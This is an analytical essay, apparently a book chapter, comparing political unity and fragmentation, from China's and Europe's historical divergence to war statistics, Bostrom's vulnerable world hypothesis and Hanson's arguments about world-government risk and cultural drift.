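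The record of disasters fits this account. Before 1750, five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe, though all such figures are very rough. China's population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third, between 1223 and 1292, during and after the Mongol invasions. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one collapse on a continental scale, the Black Death. Ko and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that these disasters slowed China's technical progress because, before modern records, much practical knowledge was never written down and was lost when the people who had it died.

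The main objection is that China was also more exposed to invasion from the steppe. Even Guangzhou, in China's far south, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is, so a divided China would have suffered terrible invasions too. Population data partly answer this objection. Population rose and fell by similar amounts in China and Europe before AD 400, when empires ruled both, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided. Clear differences appeared only after China had reunified while Europe remained divided. But the population estimates are 50 to 200 years apart, so this is weak evidence.

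### Simulating a divided continent

Diamond attributed Europe's division to its "fractured land", meaning its mountains, forests and indented coastline. Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. Even in China's traditional farming regions, more than 33 per cent of the land is above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent in Europe. The political scientist Victoria Hui also objected that Chinese unity was never inevitable and that Europe's division owed much to chance.

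Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* with a simulation that allows for both geography and luck. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to corner. The simulation starts in 1000 BCE, with every hexagon an independent state, and runs for 500 rounds of five years. Hexagons with better farmland get into more border conflicts, the winner of a war takes one hexagon from the loser, and border hexagons sometimes break away.

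If state i has total farm output Yᵢ and its opponent has Yⱼ, the probability that i wins is

Yᵢ / (Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1 / (1 + b),

where b measures how much rough terrain or extreme temperatures hinder an attack. On easy ground, where b = 0, a state with three times its opponent's output wins 75 per cent of the time. In very rugged country, where b = 2, it wins only 25 per cent of the time, and two-thirds of wars end with no land changing hands. Large states can therefore grow quickly across a plain but slow down at a mountain range.

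The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity as the probability that two randomly chosen hexagons in a region belong to the same state. In China this measure passed 0.5 by about AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500. In Europe it was about 0.2 in 1500, the value for five states of equal size. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, so they did not divide the fertile northern plain from which a single state could expand. Europe's mountains separate several productive regions of similar size.

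Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then made all farmland on the map equally productive, which had almost no effect on the result. When they removed the physical obstacles instead, Europe also unified, but a few centuries after China. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both the obstacles and the differences in farmland.

The simulation leaves out alliances and new weapons, and it never produces anything like the Mongol Empire. It also can't show whether division made Europe richer, because it doesn't include invention. It does make it less likely that Europe was divided because growing prosperity let small states defend themselves. But geography may also have affected growth directly, since the long coastline that made Europe harder to conquer also gave it cheap transport by sea.

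### Rivals or restrained rulers?

Some studies have looked for the effects of political institutions within Europe. In *Princes and Merchants* (1993), J. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer compared the growth of western European cities between 1000 and 1800. They estimate that a region under an absolutist prince lost about 100,000 city dwellers per century relative to a region without one. City growth measures commerce more than invention. Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini came closer to measuring invention in *Creativity over Time and Space* (2022), which traces where thousands of notable Europeans were born and worked. They found that clusters of creative people formed after cities gained institutions that protected economic and political freedom, and that growth in city size did not precede the clusters.

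Both results concern internal checks, not the number of rival states, but the two may be connected. Ko and colleagues argue that early division helped independent cities such as Venice and Florence emerge and helped the Catholic Church become a rival to kings. If so, rivalry helped mainly by letting internal checks develop. A country that already has such checks might lose less by having no rivals, but neither study tests this.

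Division also had economic costs. An inventor in a large empire could sell to more people, and merchants there paid fewer border tolls. A growth model by Nils-Petter Lagerlöf includes both these benefits of scale under unity and a stronger incentive to innovate under division, so even in theory division could either raise or lower growth.

### Coal, colonies and wages

Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) argues that Europe had no general lead over China until very late. He thinks the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as the Netherlands in the eighteenth century, and that Chinese markets and technology were not far behind European ones. Both regions were running short of land, which had to supply food, clothing, timber and fuel. Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal to replace firewood and could import cotton, sugar, grain and timber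 from the Americas.

*A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (Aoki, 2022) turns Pomeranz's argument into a mathematical model. At first, everyone has to farm to feed the population. Farmers make tools and cloth only part-time and don't get better at it, and any extra food supports more children. A large addition of land lets some people work full-time in manufacturing, where productivity grows with practice. Better tools then make farming more productive, which frees more people to work in manufacturing. Growth continues as long as the population does not rise too fast. The model shows that Pomeranz's explanation is coherent, but it assumes that full-time manufacturing leads to growth, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

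If Pomeranz is right about the timing, more than a thousand years of division had not put Europe clearly ahead. Division may still have mattered, since competing European states paid for the voyages and conquests that gave Britain its American imports. But competition between governments had no effect on where coal was located.

Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that rivalry raised wages by keeping death rates high. After the Black Death, survivors had more land each and earned more. They bought more goods made in cities, which were unhealthy, and rulers used the additional tax revenue to fight more wars. Armies killed far more people by spreading disease and consuming food supplies than by fighting. With fewer people sharing the land, wages stayed high. On this account, Europe became richer per person without its governments making better decisions. In Aoki's model, population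 losses from wars and epidemics have an effect similar to that of new land, but smaller than that of coal and American imports.

Voigtländer and Voth's argument seems to conflict with Ko and colleagues' view that population losses held China back. Both could be right if frequent smaller losses raised wages and left enough skilled people alive to pass on what they knew, while the collapse of an empire left too few.

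### What can two civilisations show?

Song China fits Diamond's argument poorly. Between 960 and 1279, its people developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass for navigation, and its government issued paper money. One government ruled most of the Chinese population for much of that time, so rapid invention is possible under a dominant central government. But the Song always had powerful rivals to the north, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues classify the period after 1127 as one of division. Supporters of the fragmentation thesis can therefore also cite part of the Song period as evidence.

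India and Southeast Asia were also often divided, but neither industrialised first. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that Southeast Asia had many tiny, fragile states, whereas Europe had several of medium size. This may be right, but it narrows the theory after the outcome is known. Within Europe, the Holy Roman Empire may have contained as many as 1,000 sovereign states, yet Britain industrialised before it. Britain could have benefited from competition with its neighbours without being divided itself, so the example counts only against the idea that more division is always better.

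In *Why China Succeeds*, Xia (2026) argues for unity from a position openly sympathetic to the Chinese state. Xia credits the empire with a common script, standard weights and measures, and an examination system that let talented people from ordinary families become officials. These were real advantages, but the examinations tested mastery of the Confucian classics, so they gave ambitious people all over China a reason to study the same books, which is close to what Hume feared. Mencius and Xunzi, two thinkers Xia admires, lived during the Warring States period, before China had an emperor. The Dujiangyan irrigation system, which still supplies water today, also dates from this period. Li Bing built it for the state of Qin in 256 BCE.

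Comparing periods of Chinese history is useful because it holds more things constant than comparing China with Europe. The two regions differed in religion, writing, family life, crops, coalfields and distance from the steppe. If ten possible causes of industrialisation each had an even chance of being present in either region, the regions would differ in five of them on average by luck alone, and we couldn't tell from a single industrial revolution which of the five mattered. Later industrial revolutions add little evidence, because the countries that had them could copy Britain.

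It is also hard to tell which part of rivalry mattered, because the existence of independent states was tied up with war. Galileo needed a printer outside the Inquisition's reach and found one in the Dutch Republic. When his book was published there in 1638, the Dutch were still fighting Spain for their independence, seventy years after their revolt began.

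## What does rivalry between states cost?

The Dutch made peace with Spain in 1648, but wars between states have continued. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded eight armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

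Rivalry between states caused only some of these deaths. About 76,500 people died in attacks on civilians, many of them in Sudan's civil war, and about 14,500 died in fighting between groups such as Mexican drug cartels. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, which is nearly two-fifths of the total and about one in every 87,000 people worldwide.

A world government might not prevent the other deaths, because any war under it would be a civil war. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) cites data on 38 interstate wars since 1946, averaging 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, averaging 20,858. These averages imply about 3.5 million deaths in interstate wars and 4 million in civil wars. But rival states also make civil wars deadlier. The fighting in Afghanistan killed around 30,000 people a year while the Soviet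 Union supported the government and the United States armed the rebels, and around 5,000 a year after Soviet forces withdrew and foreign support fell.

The Chinese government's mistakes caused a famine in 1959–61 that killed at least 16.5 million people, a toll on the scale of a world war. That is more than four times as many as died in battle in those 38 interstate wars, though the true gap is smaller because battle deaths leave out civilians and people who die of hunger or disease.

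### Paying for weapons

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That was $352 per person and 2.5 per cent of world output. Ukraine spent 40 per cent of its output on its military, and Russia spent 7.5 per cent.

Much of this spending is a response to rivals. Algeria, which spends a quarter of its government's budget on the military, raised that spending by 11 per cent in 2025, and Morocco raised its own by 6.6 per cent. SIPRI attributes most of both countries' spending to the tension between them, especially over Western Sahara. Taiwan spent 14 per cent more as China held larger and more complex military exercises around the island.

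A simple model shows how an arms race can leave both sides no safer. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth $40 billion, and each state's chance of getting it equals its share of their combined military spending. Each will end up spending $10 billion and have an even chance. If each spent $1 billion instead, they would have the same chance and save $18 billion between them. But if only one cut its spending to $1 billion, its chance would fall to 9 per cent. If both agreed to spend $1 billion, either could raise its chance to 84 per cent by breaking the agreement and spending about $5.3 billion.

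Some weapons make both sides safer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes the common view among nuclear strategists that missile submarines stabilised the Cold War. Neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack, so neither gained by striking first. Missiles in hardened silos could also survive an attack, but in large numbers they threatened the other side's missiles and gave that side a reason to strike early.

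A world authority couldn't save the whole 2.5 per cent that goes on military spending, because it would need forces of its own and some countries arm mainly against insurgents rather than other states, as Nigeria did when it raised its spending by 55 per cent in 2025. The Sri Lankan fertiliser ban caused an average loss equivalent to 7.3 per cent of income. If a world authority made one year-long mistake of that size every three years, the losses would roughly cancel out even a complete saving on military spending. Saving on routine military spending is therefore a fairly weak argument for ending rivalry.

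### Problems that states leave unsolved

Rivalry also makes it harder for states to cooperate. Each country is tempted to free-ride on others' cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Nuclear disarmament is harder still, because a state that disarms alone puts itself in danger. The superpowers had 70,000 warheads by 1986. Bostrom estimates that getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament.

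States do sometimes solve such problems without a central authority. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Treaties have also helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. These successes show that independent states can cooperate when the incentives to cheat are not too strong.

### A few wars cause most of the deaths

The death toll of a typical war understates how dangerous war can be. Half of the interstate wars since 1823 killed no more than about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many.

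In the mid-twentieth century, the scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. A power law with α of about 1.53 fits well for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths.

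With this value of α, a war is about 30 per cent as likely to reach ten times a given size as it is to reach that size. Wars that are ten times as deadly therefore kill about three times as many people in total. Most of the deaths come from the few largest wars, so we can learn little about the long-run average from decades of small wars. The pattern must stop at some size, because a war's death toll can't exceed the world's population.

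A small war may become a large one. Clauset and colleagues found that in wars between 1946 and 2008, annual battle deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. This raises the expected number of deaths. If a war that kills 10,000 people this year is equally likely to kill 100,000 or 1,000 next year, the expected number of deaths next year is 50,500. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, while interstate wars kept a risk of further escalation. But the evidence on interstate wars comes from only 97 yearly changes in 18 conflicts.

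### Have large wars become rarer?

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, including war, has declined. The record since the Second World War seems to support this. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003.

Clauset simulated many alternative histories to test whether luck could explain the change. Each kept the real dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical record, so the underlying risk of a large war stayed constant. 62 per cent of these histories had a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, like the one after 1939. The peaceful pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

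This test could easily miss a real improvement, because it would need another century to detect a halving in the rate of large wars. Clauset accepts that the risk may have fallen, but thinks it can't have fallen dramatically. If the risk has been constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similarly gloomy conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the rate at which conflicts began, apart from jumps during the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. But Braumoeller found no sign that conflicts had become less likely to escalate. The project's web page, *Trends in International Warfare*, says that extremely lethal wars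 are no less likely today than in the 1930s.

Braumoeller also found that the rate of new conflicts depends heavily on international order, meaning shared expectations that let countries work together, as the European powers did after Napoleon's defeat. If he is right, states can reduce the number of wars without giving up their independence, though such orders have broken down before.

### How small risks add up

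Nuclear weapons could make the next very large war much worse than the last. Bostrom cites several histories of nuclear accidents and close calls, including an accident in which an American Titan II missile exploded without setting off a nuclear blast. During the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three briefcases that controlled Soviet nuclear weapons.

Experts disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between a third and a half. Lundgren (2013), whom Bostrom cites, used a list of near misses to estimate that the two superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low.

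Even a low yearly risk adds up to a large one over time. If the chance of a disaster is r each year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − r)^n. The table starts with a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, chosen only for illustration, followed by the published estimates. The nuclear row is Lundgren's estimate spread evenly over the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 to 1991.

| Event | Basis | Chance per year | Chance of avoiding it for a century |
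|---|---|---|---|
| A war that ends civilisation | Illustrative assumption | 0.5% | 61% |
| A war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War | Clauset, if the risk is constant | about 0.56% | 57% |
| Nuclear war between the superpowers | Lundgren's estimate, if Cold War risks continued | more than 1.6% | less than 19% |

The two published estimates and the assumed 0.5 per cent refer to three different events. Civilisation survived the Second World War and might survive some nuclear wars, so neither estimate shows that the assumed figure is right. Halving the assumed risk would raise the chance of getting through a century from 61 to 78 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a world authority with a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling under a tyrant's control would have a 39 per cent chance of doing so within a century.

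### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Future inventions may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most inventions so far have been beneficial and some have been mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at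 least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom considers several ways this could happen:

- A weapon of mass destruction becomes easy to make. If one person in a million would use it, there would be about 8,000 potential attackers.
- A new technology gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first.
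- Many people gain from an activity that does a little harm each time but is disastrous in total, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- An apparently safe experiment turns out to be catastrophic.

Rivalry between states is central to the danger of a first strike. An effective global authority could order every state to give up the weapon, and could send inspectors to check that they had. It could also make reluctant states cut emissions or police dangerous laboratories. But it might not prevent the catastrophic experiment, because even perfectly coordinated states could wrongly believe the experiment was safe.

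Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear threat may be too risky, because international agreements take years and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He thinks governments might need to watch everyone constantly to stop individuals from using an easily made weapon. He imagines people wearing cameras and microphones around their necks while software looks for suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

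He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and doesn't claim that it settles the case for world government. He also lists serious objections. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. Stronger control within states may make wars between them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

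The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, that people who look for unfamiliar benefits of governance should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. Extreme scenarios can support either side, and he thinks they are a bad basis for policy. He says he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. This is a good reply to the worry about easily made weapons, but it doesn't address a first strike by a powerful state.

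In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that researchers should first map possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones. If that worked, governments could restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everyone. He also warns that totalitarian rule can produce people who want to destroy civilisation, so heavy surveillance might increase the danger. His main example of such a person comes from a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, so the warning remains a conjecture.

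### Why states fight when they could settle

If war is so destructive, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose that two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100 units, and that a war would inflict losses of 15 units on each. Each can expect 50 − 15 = 35 units from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 35 units is better for both than war.

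Bargaining can fail because states hide their strength. Suppose state A has secretly improved its army and now has a 90 per cent chance of winning. It expects 75 units from war, so it will not accept less. State B still thinks the two are equally strong and will concede no more than 65. If B knew the truth, both would prefer an 85-15 split to war. But B has no reason to believe A's claim to be stronger, because a weak state would say the same thing to get a better deal.

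A second reason is that states can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose that A and B are equally strong today, but A will have a 90 per cent chance of winning in ten years. B could then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so A could demand the whole territory. B may therefore attack now, while it can still expect 35 units. A might promise to be generous later, but nothing would force it to keep its word. A technology that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first creates a similar problem, because neither side can trust the other's promise to wait.

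Fearon also considered disputes over things that states can't divide, but he thought this less important, because states can usually make up the difference with money or other concessions.

If the first explanation is right, wars should become easier to settle as they go on, because fighting should reveal who is stronger. Clauset and colleagues point out that this suggests wars should usually become less intense, but they found no general tendency for wars to become more or less intense. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a war that ends in a settlement drops out of their yearly data.

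On Fearon's account, states can reach a deal that reflects their strength without going to war. But the deal still depends on who would win a war, so each side has a reason to keep buying weapons even if nobody ever uses them. Ending that expense would require someone to enforce agreements and protect borders whatever the balance of power.

A world authority that acted as enforcer would have commitment problems of its own. A province that gave up its weapons would have to trust the authority to keep its promises afterwards. Researchers have suggested that similar distrust between governments and rebels helps explain why civil wars last longer than wars between states.

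### Competing without conquest

In peaceful rivalry, a country attracts customers by selling what they want and migrants by offering a better life, and other countries copy its policies when they think those policies work. To conquer, a country only needs to be better at war. Some scholars think conquest is less profitable than it used to be, because a modern economy is harder to seize than farmland or mines, although Bostrom notes that others disagree.

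Trade can supply an alternative quickly, as it did when Sri Lanka bought rice abroad. Imitation is slower, but it can change a country's policies without changing its government or borders.

Scientific competition is harder to separate from conflict. Researchers who race for a prize may duplicate one another's work, but the losers can still use the winner's discovery. A race for a weapon is much more dangerous. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance of this and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. He thinks competing AI developers could face a similar choice.

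Suppose an authority enforced peace but left states free to run their own affairs. Of the five protective processes Bostrom identified in a divided world, only invasion would disappear completely. If borders stayed open, people could still emigrate, and states could still adopt foreign technology and learn from successful neighbours. A badly run state would still fall behind, but no stronger state could conquer it, so its government might last as long as it could control its own people.

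This would sometimes have terrible results. Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in January 1979, after its rule had killed more than a million people. Under enforced peace, Vietnam couldn't have done so without the central authority's permission. The authority could intervene itself, but it would then be deciding which governments deserved to survive. War doesn't reliably remove bad governments, though. The Korean War of 1950–53 killed a huge number of people and left North Korea's government in place.

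The states would keep most of their protection from one another's mistakes but have much less protection from the mistakes of the authority, which could bind them all at once.

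## Would a world without rival societies decline?

An authority that can bind everyone can ruin everyone with one bad enough decision. Robin Hanson bases his first argument against world government on this risk in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs a thousand safe months in a row. Hanson thinks having a divided mind helps most people, because the part that wants to die rarely wins over the rest.

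Hanson calls a mood or belief suicidal if it makes a government refuse to listen to reason and leads to its destruction, even if nobody wanted to die. When one of many powers destroys itself, others take over its place and resources, but nobody would be left to do so if a world government destroyed its whole civilisation. Over a long enough period, even very rare moods occur. Hanson reckons that a universal government whose mood changed every second would need about 10²⁰ safe moods in a row to last a trillion years.

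Something like this happened to the Xhosa of southern Africa in 1856 and 1857. Many of them killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because a prophecy promised that the dead would rise and the colonists would disappear. Tens of thousands of people died, and the neighbouring British colony took much of their land. The belief ruined the Xhosa but not their neighbours, as we would expect from Hanson's argument. But decades of war with that colony had helped make the prophecy attractive, so rivalry helped cause the disaster as well as limit it.

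### When are rivals safer?

Hanson's argument depends on how often one power's ruin spreads to the others. Suppose a single authority has a probability p of destroying civilisation in any year. Each of N rivals has the same probability p of ruining itself, and a share s of those ruins takes everyone else down too. The probability that the rivals destroy civilisation in a given year is then

1 − (1 − sp)^N,

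which is very close to Nsp when p is small. Rivals are therefore safer only while s is below 1/N. For five powers the limit is 20 per cent, and for nine, the number of states with nuclear weapons, it is 11 per cent.

The table assumes that p is 0.1 per cent a year, purely for illustration, and that a new power replaces each ruined one.

| Arrangement | Chance that civilisation survives 1,000 years |
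|---|---|
| A single authority | 37% |
| Five rivals, 5% of ruins spread to everyone | 78% |
| Five rivals, 20% spread | 37% |
| Five rivals, 50% spread | 8% |
| Five rivals, 5% spread, but half of all ruinous moods strike every power at once | 54% |
| Five rivals, 5% spread, plus a 0.1% yearly risk of a war that ends civilisation | 29% |

Shared moods reduce the advantage of having rivals, but they don't change the 20 per cent limit, because a mood that affects every power at once would have ruined the single authority too. War can remove the advantage altogether. In the second row, rivals keep their advantage only if the risk of a war that ends civilisation stays below 0.075 per cent a year, or about one such war in 1,300 years.

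The calculation also uses the same p for a rival and a world authority. Fear of enemies might make a government more prone to desperate beliefs. If that fear doubled each rival's risk, the limit for five powers would fall to 10 per cent. But a world authority might be harder to stop once it had gone wrong, which would raise its risk.

Nobody knows the value of s. One reader replied to Hanson that most mass suicides in history occurred when a community lost a battle and chose death over capture, which left the winners alive. That suggests s was near zero for most of history. Nuclear weapons have probably raised it a great deal. Hanson notes that under nuclear deterrence, a nation survives only while nobody who can launch the missiles becomes suicidal. The same reader suggested that a world government could reduce the number of people who can launch them.

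### Moods that last

Hanson's arithmetic treats each mood as independent of the last. The reader objected that political opinion moves gradually, and that a new mood must last about four years to win a majority in the American Congress. Both points are reasonable, but they interact awkwardly.

Suppose a ruinous mood prevails in 10 per cent of months. If each month is an independent draw, the first ruinous month arrives after ten months on average. If the constitution lets a mood take effect only after it has lasted three months in a row, disaster arrives after about 92 years on average. Now suppose moods persist, so that a ruinous month is followed by another 90 per cent of the time. Ruinous moods then begin less often, and the first arrives after about seven and a half years. But the three-month rule now adds only two years, because most ruinous moods outlast it. A four-year rule would delay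 disaster by more than a thousand years on average.

So a delay protects a government from its bad moods when the delay is much longer than those moods usually last. But it would also slow the government's response to a real emergency, and some bad beliefs, such as the ideologies of the twentieth century, lasted for decades.

No fixed delay can keep a constant risk from adding up over a trillion years. A civilisation has a good chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling. If it were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in every later one, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Hanson suspects the risk would rise instead. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) he points out that large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more dependent on one another, until their owners replace them. Legal codes also grow more tangled, older firms grow more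 slowly, and empires rise and fall. He later added a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. But those states had neighbours who could attack them when they weakened, so the study can't show how quickly a state without neighbours would decay.

### Cultural drift

Hanson's second argument requires only that most societies follow the same norms, with or without a world government. In *Our Big Oops* he compares humanity to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver corrects its course quickly enough for its speed and the curves ahead. He thinks natural selection among cultures has made these corrections for humanity. This process works only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in the norms themselves.

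Hanson argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, a few hundred national cultures have absorbed the peasant ones, and he thinks a single culture shared by the world's elites now dominates the national cultures. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival, and cultures rarely die out.

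Hanson thinks technology and business methods are still advancing at record rates, because a firm can try a new method by itself. He worries instead about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as how long young people should study and when they should marry. A couple who want six children will struggle if housing and careers suit families with one or two.

Hanson's best example of harmful drift is falling fertility. If women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is more than a quarter smaller than the last. He also suggests that norms on mental illness, regulation, and spending on education and medicine are drifting harmfully, but these examples are weaker. Richer people may spend more on medicine because they want to live longer, and a norm can be wasteful without threatening a society's survival.

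If current trends continue, Hanson expects population and the economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups with high fertility, such as the Amish and the Haredim, would eventually take over. These groups now double about every twenty years, and at that rate a group of one million would reach eight billion in about 260 years. Hanson expects their descendants to grow rich, create another shared world culture and start drifting again.

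Hanson thinks all this is happening now, in a world of about two hundred states. If he is right, independent governments offer little protection when their people copy the same norms, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A world authority could make the problem worse by sending every child to the same kind of school, which would break up the insular groups. But it could also protect them from stronger neighbours.

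### Would innovation stop?

Hanson relies on growth models in which people produce ideas, so fewer people produce fewer ideas. If each person produced as many ideas as before, but every generation were a quarter smaller than the last, the present generation and all later ones would together produce only four times as many ideas as the present one alone.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay sympathetic to Hanson, calls this the weakest part of his argument. It notes that Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, wrote that his results were not a forecast. It also quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population, and that ten billion people is already a lot. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics. But industrialisation gives Boyd some support, since it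 began in Britain, which had a far smaller population than China.

Hanson accepts that cheap AI as capable as people could replace the missing inventors, but he doubts that it will arrive before innovation slows in 50 to 100 years. The essay calls this doubt too pessimistic given recent progress. Even if such AI did arrive, the norms could keep drifting.

Another critique, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, argues that selection is working as it should if the Amish replace a culture that has too few children. Hanson calls drift a danger to humanity, but the losses he describes, such as liberal values and several centuries of innovation, matter mainly to members of the declining culture. He agrees that drift would not mean human extinction. The second argument therefore predicts a long decline followed by replacement, which is much less final than the suicide predicted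 by the first.

There is no easy remedy either. Hanson thinks splitting the world into many small, insular groups would help, but would greatly reduce innovation. He thinks reviving poverty, war and disease might also help, but the harm would be even more obvious. Subsidising unusual communities would achieve little if their children joined the majority. Governments could try to shape culture deliberately, but their past attempts have mostly failed, some terribly.

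### Competence in the service of a bad goal

Hanson's third argument is partly a worry about futarchy, a system of government he proposed in which people vote on measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He hopes it would be far more competent than existing governments, and says he can't think of a more promising solution to cultural drift.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, however, Hanson suggests that weak government may have been a big reason past societies had so much competition. A more competent government could manage many things that governments now leave to competing firms, families and towns. Its society would decline faster if its goals were harmful, but it might reverse the drift if they were good. Hanson thinks that if there were many independent governments, this wider spread of results would help in the long run because the successful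 societies would outlast the others, though the transition could be painful.

A world government would not produce such a spread of results. Hanson thinks today's forms of government are too incompetent to run a world for long, which limits the danger. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging while culture drifted and the population shrank "comfortably toward extinction", and its residents might not even complain. Such a government could decline this way even though it was excellent at preserving its goals and never went through a suicidal mood.

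No country has tried futarchy, so both the hope and the fear are untested. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that an effective government does more harm than an ineffective one when its policy is wrong. China's grain collection in 1959 was so deadly partly because officials could carry it out.

### What selection between societies has favoured

Hanson assumes that competition between societies once kept their norms healthy. Peter Turchin's *Multilevel Selection II* (2026) offers a way to examine this. Multilevel selection acts on groups and their members at the same time, often in opposite directions. For example, a duke who takes his province out of a kingdom keeps its taxes, so selection within the kingdom favours leaving. But large states tend to defeat small ones, so selection between states favours kingdoms whose dukes stay.

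Suppose the duke collects 100 units of tax and sends 20 to the king. If he leaves, he keeps all 100 unless a stronger neighbour conquers him and takes everything. He gains by leaving if the chance of conquest is below 20 per cent. The more dangerous the neighbours are, the more reason he has to stay.

Turchin writes that the territory of modern France has been through this process repeatedly. The Romans divided Gaul into about 300 districts that followed the lands of its tribes. The Carolingian empire later absorbed them, then broke up in the ninth century into kingdoms, duchies, counties and sometimes single castles. The Capetian kings reunited the country, starting with the castles near Paris. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Cultural Multilevel Selection*, he argues that rulers want absolute power, nobles want to contribute nothing and commoners would rather avoid taxes and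 war, but intense competition between states forces them to cooperate.

The broader evidence comes from Seshat, a databank on past societies. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2021) concludes that interactions between states were the most important way whole societies changed. These included competition and war, but also cultural exchange and selective imitation. A test of 17 theories, which UCLA Anderson Review described in 2023, found that military technology and productive farming drove the rise of complex societies.

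This supports Hanson's claim that outside competition disciplines a society from within. But it doesn't show that competition kept norms healthy in a sense peasants would have recognised. The states that won were good at fighting and at feeding large populations. Competition also tended to replace many small states with fewer large ones, which reduced the variety that Hanson's steering depends on.

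Turchin's account also suggests that a world state might not last, because without foreign enemies a province would have less to fear from leaving. Breaking up into rivals again would limit the damage from drift, but it could begin with a civil war.

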